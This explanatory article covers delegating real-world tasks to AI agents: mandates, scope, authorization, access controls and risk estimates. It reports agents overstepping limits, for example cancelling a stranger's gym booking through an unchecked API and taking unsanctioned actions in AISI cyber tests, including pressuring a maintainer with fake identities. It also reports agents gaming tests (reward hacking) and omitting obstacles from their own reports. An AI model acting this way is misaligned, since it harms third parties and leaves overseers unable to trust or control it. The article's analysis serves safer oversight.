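# Delegating real-world actions to AI agents: permissions, contact with other people, and responsibility

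## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. While a chatbot can tell its user when a gym class starts, an agent can also log in and book it. Delegating work to an agent therefore means giving it access to real accounts and systems, many of which other people own or also use. Whoever delegates the work has to decide what the agent may do there, whose agreement it needs, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

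### The gym-class case

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who worked for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, had an agent book gym classes for him because the popular ones filled up fast. He was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate other software, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Bird described the episode in a blog post that he has since deleted, and ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, published a fuller account on 10 August 2026.

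The gym's booking software had an API, an interface through which programs send requests to a server. While working on the bookings, the agent found that the server accepted reservations months beyond the window the gym allowed its members. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the server did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the member in first place, which moved Bird up to third.

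Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the server returned "403 Forbidden", the standard refusal, when the agent tried to make a reservation or join a waiting list on another member's behalf. Only the cancellation request lacked this permission check. The removed member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. The agent apologized and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, promised to leave other people's places alone. Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software supplier about the flaw, which he approved for sending, but nobody appears to have told the member.

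Accounts differ on when the agent cancelled the reservation, which matters for blame. The Indian Express (2026) says the agent cancelled it after Bird asked about the waiting list, in an attempt to answer his question. The Next Web interprets the ABC account to mean that the agent cancelled it unprompted, before he asked. In both versions, he did not ask the agent to remove anyone.

The public evidence is thin. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but did not say that it had. The account of the removal comes from the ABC report, which quoted the agent's messages. The software supplier told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber-security agency, issued a notice about the incident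 the next day, but took its facts from ABC. The case is therefore better as an illustration than as proof of anything about agents in general.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Bird was the agent's *principal*, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Anthropic uses the word more widely, to cover itself and the operators who build products on its models as well as end users. Bird was also the agent's *operator*, since he ran the software himself. A *third party* is anyone affected by an agent's actions who is not its principal, developer or operator. Here the third parties included the member who lost a place, the gym and the gym's software supplier.

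The word "principal" has a history in economics, where the principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives, who may then withhold information or serve those motives instead. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they note controlled experiments in which models concealed their aims. They expect that, more often, people will state a goal imperfectly and a system will meet it in a way nobody wanted. The gym case looks like an example of this, since the cancellation served Bird's goal and nobody has suggested that it served any other.

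Bird had given the agent a *mandate*, a statement of what an agent is to do, what it may not do and when it must ask. As far as the published accounts show, his contained only the first part. A mandate's *scope* is the set of actions, systems and people it covers. Bird's covered booking a class in his name but not cancelling someone else's reservation. *Overreach* is an action outside the scope that an agent takes in pursuit of the task.

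*Authorization* is permission from someone entitled to give it. Bird could authorize the agent to use his own membership, but not to book months ahead, because the gym set the booking window, or to cancel another member's place, because he had no say over it. If his mandate had told the agent to remove whoever was ahead of him, the cancellation would have been within scope but still unauthorized.

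An agent may be technically able to do things outside its scope and authorization. The server accepted the cancellation, which shows only that nothing stopped it. According to The Next Web, Graham Barlow of TechRadar blamed the booking system, which he said should never have been so easy to break. That may be a fair criticism of the supplier, but a missing check is a software defect and doesn't give anyone permission to exploit it. The difference between what is possible and what is permitted seldom matters much here to a person using the gym's website, which presumably has no button for cancelling a stranger's booking. An agent that sends requests straight to the server isn't limited to the options on the website.

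### How a goal becomes a series of actions

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. The model first reads the goal and a description of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. It then writes a *tool call*, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. A separate program executes the call and adds the result, such as a web page or an error message, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call, and the loop continues until the model treats the task as finished or meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

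The model only produces text, and any effect outside it comes from another program carrying out a call. In the gym case, the call would have contained the server's name for the cancel operation and an identifier pointing to another member. Its text would have differed from that of a legitimate cancellation only in the identifier.

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. A conventional booking script would send a fixed request when the booking window opened and report failure if the class was full. It could not have cancelled a stranger's reservation, because its code contains no such request. Anthropic similarly distinguishes workflows, in which language models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs the process. It recommends using the simplest system that will do the job and keeping agents for open-ended problems where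 nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. Unpredictability is therefore part of the reason to use an agent, since a script could handle a task whose steps could all be listed in advance.

Some of the uncertainty about what an agent will do comes from the request. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people delegate through brief, underspecified instructions and so hand over considerable discretion. More comes from the loop, since each call depends on what the last one returned, and the principal has usually not seen the system on the other end. Bird, for example, could not have forbidden by name the use of a flaw he did not know existed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, also warns that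 identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models choose their words partly at random and because the surrounding text and conditions change. A successful trial run is therefore some evidence about the next run, but it does not guarantee that the agent will act the same way.

It is hard to measure how often this discretion leads to overreach. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. Those posts contained 6,623 separate instances. Agents acted outside the intended task in 7.5% of the instances, took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%, bypassed security controls in 1.3%, and asked for permission needlessly in 1.2%. These are shares of complaints from people who chose to post, so they are weak evidence of how often tasks go wrong. The researchers also showed written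 scenarios to 73 experienced users. Of the 17 who rated a scenario in which an agent bypassed a security control, 5 had experienced this themselves. Participants judged the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Bird seems to have learned of the removal only because the agent's message mentioned it.

Pochampally and colleagues, cited by Mittal and colleagues, found that users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authorization, even when they rated the final output a success.

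### Relying on an agent and trusting it

Delegation involves both reliance and trust, though people use the two words almost interchangeably. Relying on an agent means counting on it for a particular result, because it has a good record or because the result can be checked. A person who trusts an agent leaves to its judgement things they have not specified and will not check. Bird could rely on the agent for bookings because he could look at his account to see whether he had a place. When he asked about the waiting list, he was trusting the agent to know which means were acceptable, though he probably didn't think of it that way.

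The trust a task requires depends partly on how easily someone can check the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a mathematical proof or a formally verified program allows "trustless" delegation, because a checker can confirm the result no matter who produced it. Open-ended research needs either a delegate who has earned considerable trust or expensive oversight. But checking a result doesn't check the means used to achieve it. Bird's account would have correctly shown him in third place on the list, but not how he got there.

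Tomašev and colleagues define well-calibrated trust as trust that matches the delegate's true capabilities. The gym case suggests that this definition is too narrow for agents that act on shared systems. The agent was capable enough to find the flaw, which a weaker one might have missed. But Bird lacked evidence about whether it would stay within bounds, and an agent's skill at finding ways to reach a goal does not provide that evidence.

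### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame or credit. Someone who tells an agent to get them to the front of a queue, knowing that it can only do so by removing the people ahead, deserves blame for the result, whether or not any law forbids it. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in The Next Web, came close to saying this of Bird, who had asked about first place when no legitimate feature could give it to him. The argument depends on the order of events, which is disputed. If the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked, his question cannot have prompted the cancellation. Even if he asked first, asking whether something is possible falls well short of ordering it.

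*Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and put it right, and it can fall on a person who did nothing blameworthy. Even on the kindest view of Bird's conduct, the removed member was owed an explanation and, if possible, their place back. Telling the supplier about the flaw met part of the duty, but the part owed to the member seems to have gone unmet.

Permission to act can also end before accountability for the action does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for digital identities for agents, separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's right to trade then lapses, but Alice should presumably still have to account for the trades. Organisations can make clear who has this duty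 by naming an *agent owner*, the person who answers for a particular agent.

*Legal liability* is narrower and covers what a court can impose, such as a penalty or an order to pay compensation. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code cover conduct of this kind, and each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorized. A user who asked only for a place in a class may not have known that, and so could owe the member an explanation without having committed any of those offences. No one has reported charges. The agent cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so any liability could fall on the user, the makers of the model and the agent software, and perhaps the operator of the booking system.

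### Instructions and access controls

Two kinds of limit can keep an agent within its scope, and they fail in different ways. One is an *instruction*, text that the model reads and tends to follow because of its training. Instructions can come from the model's developer, the operator or the user. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, including which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in the details of an underspecified request while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists staying within bounds as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

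A user can write instructions too. After the gym story, Barlow began adding a line to every agent prompt, telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. That line would have ruled out both the early bookings and the cancellation, even if its writer hadn't known that either was possible. But it works only if the model follows it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An outsider can also plant competing instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

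The other kind of limit is an *access control*, a mechanism outside the model that allows or refuses an action regardless of what the model decides. The gym's server had access controls on two of its requests. When Bird ordered the agent to restore the removed member, the agent tried, but the server refused. The same check on cancellations would have prevented the member's removal, however the agent had interpreted its task.

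An access control covers only the requests that somebody thought to check, and it does not account for an action's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to write to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and no control stops it, because its permissions allow the deletion. The guidance recommends combining explicit "do-not-do" rules with constraints that agents cannot override.

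The agent's operator can impose such a control too, as well as the system's owner. A separate program executes every tool call, so the operator can make that program block certain calls, or offer the model fewer tools. Bird could have given his agent one tool that booked and cancelled classes under his own membership number, and no other access to the server. Anthropic reports using the same approach on a harmless problem. Its coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is working in, until the engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths. The model then used the tool without error.

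An agent with a single booking tool stops being useful when the gym changes its software or its user wants something slightly different, which removes much of the reason to use an agent instead of a script. Under the principle of least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its current task needs, which sacrifices some of that usefulness for safety. Bird, by contrast, wrote that he still thought his agent's broad permissions were worth granting, even though "the same generosity that made it useful gave it room to overachieve".

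## Deciding which tasks to delegate and how far to trust the agent

Bird accepted the risk of broad permissions because they made his agent useful. Whether that trade is sensible depends on the task. Someone deciding what to delegate has to estimate how much damage the agent could do in the task and how likely it is to do it. The potential damage is usually easier to estimate, because that mostly requires understanding the task rather than the agent.

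### Properties of the task

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven properties of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Four of them matter especially for an agent with access to real accounts:

- *Criticality* is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects.
- *Verifiability* is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.
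- *Contextuality* is how much background the agent needs and how sensitive that material is. An agent that reads a whole inbox to plan a holiday exposes far more than one that receives only the dates.

The other seven are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources the task needs, the constraints on it, and how subjective success is.

The list has no separate entry for the task's effects on other people. Criticality or constraints could cover them, but they deserve their own question. Booking a gym class was a trivial task for Bird, and he could have lived with any failure, but someone else lost a place. A principal who considers only their own losses will tend to delegate too much, because they get the benefit while part of the harm falls on people they may never hear from.

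Small changes to a task can greatly alter these properties. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, so a person can often keep the irreversible step and delegate the rest. They also propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a piece of work only if someone can check its outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it further. For example, "Get prices from every hotel in town with a room for 200 people" is much easier to check than "Find a good venue for the conference".

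For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, Tomašev and colleagues would skip the elaborate assessment, since it could take more time and effort than the task is worth. For high-consequence tasks, monitoring an agent closely enough may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. The researchers also warn that models tend to follow instructions and please their users, which may make an agent less likely to challenge a request. So the person delegating can't count on it to turn down an unsuitable task.

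Tomašev and colleagues support their proposed framework with research on human organisations and earlier AI systems, but they do not test whether people who follow it have fewer failures. They also leave the delegator to decide how much weight to give each property.

### Small risks over many tasks

A low chance of failure on one task can become a substantial chance over many. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 0.5% chance of overreaching on each task, and the tasks are independent of each other. Its chance of staying in scope on all of 40 tasks is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one overreach. In general, for a chance *p* per task and *n* tasks, the chance of at least one overreach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per task, at least one overreach becomes more likely than not after 139 tasks, which someone delegating one task every working day would reach in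 about 28 weeks.

Real tasks are seldom fully independent. An agent that misunderstands a standing instruction may repeat the same mistake every time. In the extreme case, where either all 40 tasks go wrong or none do, the chance of any incident is only 0.5%, but if one happens, there are 40. The average is still 0.2 incidents per 40 tasks, the same as if the tasks were independent.

The size of the harm can matter more than how often it happens. In an example with invented figures, a firm is considering giving an agent two weekly jobs for 40 weeks. One is rearranging an employee's calendar. The agent sometimes moves meetings it should have left alone, and somebody spends half an hour putting them back. The other is emailing clients about overdue bills. The agent might send one client the details of another's account, and no one could take that back.

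| Job | Chance of overreach per task | Cost of each overreach | Average cost over 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the calendar | 2% | $30 | $24 |
| Emailing clients | 0.5% | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Drafting the emails for an employee to send | 0.5% | $30 if the employee notices, $6,000 if not | about $125 |

The agent makes mistakes four times as often with the calendar as with the emails, but each calendar mistake costs a fiftieth as much. If each task saves the firm $20 of work, the total saving is $800 before any costs. Delegating the calendar is clearly worthwhile, while letting the agent send the emails loses $400 on average. Having it draft the emails for an employee to check comes out about $475 ahead, even if checking each draft costs $5. The last row assumes that the employee notices nine bad drafts in ten.

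An average can hide the size of a single loss and who is harmed. A firm that could not survive a $6,000 loss should not treat it as a cost of $30 on each of 200 tasks. The client whose account details went to a stranger is harmed too, but gets no share of the $800.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of overreach. If that rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, letting the agent send the emails would leave the firm about $680 ahead, compared with about $590 if the agent only drafted them. So the firm needs to know how often agents overreach.

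### What tests measure

Most of the published figures come from tests that developers and outside organisations run on the models. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps control of the findings.

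Cheating is only indirect evidence of overreach. An agent that fakes a result may stay within its scope, whereas the gym agent exceeded its scope to get a real result, moving Bird up the list. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that the two are connected because models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the work. Gray Swan also argues that the target rate of cheating should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

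A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe for every task. An agent that reads email from strangers also has to resist prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the prompt injection benchmark, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. But OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the reward hacking ranking. Someone choosing a model should first compare how models do on the failure their task makes most likely.

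Other tests of cheating give different figures for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a test run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its rate was 11%, compared with the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 earlier models chances to skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that scored them, and their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

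Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as leaving the stated scope of a test or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, which is closer to overreach. According to The Decoder, every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Evidently, a model that understands a clearly stated boundary may still cross it.

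*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR had collected 44 by May 2026, of which 18 came from its own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. It believes that most of the publicly documented cases happened in real use. METR scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly overreached and how far it went to hide what it had done. The agent did both in 25 incidents, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

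METR excluded tests built to provoke such behaviour, so its list shows that the behaviour also occurs outside them. The list can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody counted the tasks that went well and METR chose the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own tests. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. This may only be because Anthropic published more detail than others. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

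### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, gives two reasons. The model was worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it could continue a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet" the company's standard.

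The same model had improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent is not much use if it gives up at the first obstacle, such as a full gym class or a refused request. But an agent trained to persist also has to recognize when an obstacle was put there to keep people out.

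OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' work. GPT-6 Astra was the version OpenAI released before the one it withheld, and OpenAI had described it as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope. The similar ratings suggest that OpenAI returned to roughly that level on scope, without clearly improving on it.

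The problem with reporting remained. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that OpenAI is investigating the cause. The agent's own summary is therefore a poor way to check what it did. If the agent had left the full class and the waiting list out of its account of the gym booking, the booking would have looked like a success. Although GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, its reports still need to be checked against other evidence.

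### Why the rates do not carry over to ordinary use

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one safety test and worse in another, which shows how much a figure can depend on the test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company built a test of whether a model attacks anything beyond its permitted target. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases with its safeguards off. AISI tested the same two models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software it depends on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs GPT-6 Astra carried on even though its instructions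 ruled out everything not listed.

The figures show that a model can keep to its scope perfectly in one setting and often leave it in another, and that a newer model can look better or worse than an older one depending on who designs the test. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary office work, because AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards and few people ask an agent to attack a network.

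A test gives an agent opportunities to misbehave and measures how often it takes them. A person delegating work needs the rate per task, which also depends on how often opportunities arise. Gray Swan's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1% of opportunities. At that rate, an agent would cheat on about 0.4% of tasks if one task in ten offered a single chance to cheat, and on nearly 12% if every task offered three. The numbers of chances here are hypothetical, and a user will rarely know the real ones.

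Pressure also raises the rate of harmful choices. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks in which the safe method keeps failing and a harmful shortcut works. On average, the models made harmful choices 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under it. OpenAI's o3, which had the lowest rate without pressure, went from 2.2% to 10.5%, and to 40.3% when the researchers also gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist pressure better. But an agent faces similar pressure when a class is fully booked or a payment is rejected, so a test without it would probably understate the risk.

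Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or attack a simulated target because it believes nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra records more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, and AISI noted that such recognition could have influenced its own results. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that evaluations of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users don't share, demonstrate behaviour that may never occur in real settings, so researchers also need evidence from real use. Tests can also miss misconduct. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in its records, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

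Developers' comparisons between models can also leave out the absolute rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult business scenarios, such as ones where an agent could delete data or share a dashboard too widely. That could mean a fall from 20% to 2.2% or from 1% to 0.11%, which would justify quite different decisions about the overdue bills. Published rates are most useful for ruling out models that do badly on several tests, and much less useful for estimating the risk of a particular job.

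### Widening an agent's freedom on its record

A principal can also gather evidence from the agent's own work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy should not be fixed, and that the delegator should keep reassessing the agent as results come in. They distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, in which the agent may set its own sub-goals. The firm with the overdue bills might first have the agent draft every reminder. If an employee sent the drafts unchanged for several months, the firm could let the agent send routine reminders itself but only draft messages about disputed bills. If the agent then made a serious mistake, the firm would go back to having it draft every reminder.

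The record has to come from sources other than the agent's own reports, which OpenAI found can omit obstacles. The firm could check the emails that left its server and the client records the agent opened. A record also applies only to one version of the model, with the tools and instructions it had at the time. GPT-6.1 Astra was a newer member of a family that people already used, and it was worse at staying in scope. A firm that switched to a new model and kept the old permissions would be relying on a different system's record. AISI warns, as The Decoder reports, that the harm from cheating can grow with a model's capability even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

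The main objection to this approach is that a good record on small tasks is weak evidence about rare, large failures. One reason is that it takes many tasks to establish a low failure rate. An agent with a 5% chance of overreaching on each task would still complete 40 tasks without overreaching about 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the firm would need about 600 faultless tasks in a row, and for a rate below one in 10,000 it would need about 30,000. These figures assume that the tasks are alike and that somebody would notice every fault.

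More data of the same kind would not solve the rest of the problem. An agent may send 600 routine reminders without encountering a large sum of money, a hostile email or a locked account, so its record wouldn't show how it handles them. Gray Swan's argument about low-stakes cheating implies that an agent that cheats on small tasks is a poor candidate for large ones, but an agent that is honest on small tasks may still cheat when it has a stronger reason to.

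Given this objection, an agent's record can justify less checking only for the same kind of work, where mistakes are frequent enough to show up and minor enough to learn from. For much larger tasks, the firm would do better to start by considering the worst harm a single action could do, and to whom. If neither the firm nor its clients could bear that harm, the number of reminders the agent has sent correctly should not change the decision.

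## Writing the mandate: what the agent may do, may not do and must ask about

An instruction such as "Sort out my phone bill" gives only the desired result, as Bird's request seems to have done. It could mean paying the bill, disputing a charge, moving to a cheaper plan or leaving the provider, and an agent with access to the account might do any of these. A full mandate specifies which one the principal wants, how the agent may do it and when it has to stop.

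### The parts of a mandate

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access along the way, and when it must pause. A usable mandate divides this up further. Suppose that the phone bill is usually $45, that it rose to $68 in June, and that the customer shares the account with a sister. The request could become:

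- *Goal.* Find out why my June bill was $68 instead of $45. If the provider charged me by mistake, get the money back.
- *Permitted means.* Read my bills, and use the provider's website and customer chat as any customer could. Tell the provider only things that are true.
- *Systems and people.* Work only on my account, and only on the line ending in 417. The other line is my sister's, so do not open or change it. Contact nobody except the provider's customer service.
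- *Money and time.* Spend nothing. Stop at 6 p.m. on Friday, even if you have not finished.
- *Ask first.* Ask me before you accept a partial refund, change the plan, agree to a contract or send proof of identity.
- *Stop conditions.* Stop once the provider confirms a refund. Also stop, and tell me, if it looks as though someone else is using my account.
- *If you are blocked.* Try the chat once more the next day. If that fails, tell me what happened and do not look for another way.

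The rules on means and on being blocked matter most when the agent can't complete the task honestly. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026. A user tells the agent to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers are exempt. The agent may not invent a death in the family and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

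A spending limit needs careful wording because an agent could take a budget as an instruction to buy. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a $100 budget for a coffee maker doesn't mean the user wants one to arrive tomorrow. A limit also doesn't catch every bad payment. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The agent must still stop if the supplier's bank details change, which, as Clubic points out, is a common sign of fraud.

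A mandate needs to identify systems exactly. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave OpenAI models an exercise with a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web domain. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Similarly, a mandate to handle a phone bill is safer if it gives the account number rather than the provider's name.

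The agent can help the user write the mandate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent replies with a proposed mandate that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The agent books nothing until the user has had a chance to correct the proposal. The October 2025 Model Spec also suggests storing the agreed limits in a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that other software can check and enforce them.

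### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A mandate can list what the agent may do, what it may not do, or both. The customer could write only a forbidden list (spend no money, do not change the plan, do not cancel the line) or only a permitted list (read my bills, use the customer chat, ask for a refund). The same action could be allowed under one list but not the other.

| Possible action | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
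|---|---|---|
| Asking for a refund in the chat | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cancelling the line | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Reading the sister's call records to compare charges | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Downloading the usage record that proves the charge is wrong | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Accepting a $20 credit in the chat in return for staying two more years | Arguably allowed | Arguably allowed |

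The list of forbidden actions misses harms that its writer didn't think of, such as the intrusion on the sister's privacy. The list of permitted actions prevents that intrusion, but it also rules out a harmless download that the agent needs. When a list of permitted actions is incomplete, the agent usually does too little, and the user finds out because the task stalls. Gaps in a list of forbidden actions are more dangerous because the agent can do something harmful without anyone noticing.

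Neither list deals well with the $20 credit, because "use the customer chat" covers anything a customer can agree to there. A broad permission therefore needs some prohibitions. Barlow's one-line safeguard, given in full in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, lets the agent use an ordinary user's options but forbids, among other things, altering another person's booking or account. Even so, the agent could reserve every class in the week just in case, as an ordinary user can, and take places from other members without breaking any of Barlow's rules.

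For most tasks, it is better to list the means and systems the agent may use and the people it may contact, then add a short list forbidding the worst things it could do within those limits.

### The AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

A mandate can name its targets carefully and still leave a large gap, as AISI's experience in July 2026 shows. To compare two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The prompt told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of data. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI also gave the agents internet access to download tools, but did not tell them what else they could or could not do with it.

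AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The OpenAI model's actions involved real accounts and services outside the simulation. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

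The missing instruction about the internet was only one possible cause. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe wrongly that they had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. But in some runs, agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended. Clearer wording might have prevented some of the 19 actions, though probably not all. In AISI's other simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried on even when its instructions ruled out everything not listed.

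The figures are weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

The test suggests that a mandate should also state what each tool is for and what the agent should do if it can't complete the task within scope. "Use the internet only to download software, and do not create accounts or contact anyone" would have covered the gap in AISI's prompt. Without instructions for failure, an agent that believes it can't complete the task within scope has only the goal to guide it. The phone-bill mandate, for example, tells the agent to report back after a second attempt.

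### What developers' rules tell their models

A model also has rules from its developer, which matter when a mandate leaves something out or conflicts with another instruction. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec required the model to stay within the agreed scope without exception, even where going beyond it looked better for the user. If the model could not finish the task within that scope, it had to tell the user and ask for a wider one. The current version keeps this strict limit, according to Clubic. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that it also has a new note against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not email the phone company should therefore not ask a second agent to do it.

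OpenAI also tells its models to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. For example, if a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Until October 2026 this was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. It is now a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly set it aside. thezvi regrets the change, but it may make little practical difference because users could already authorize particular side effects.

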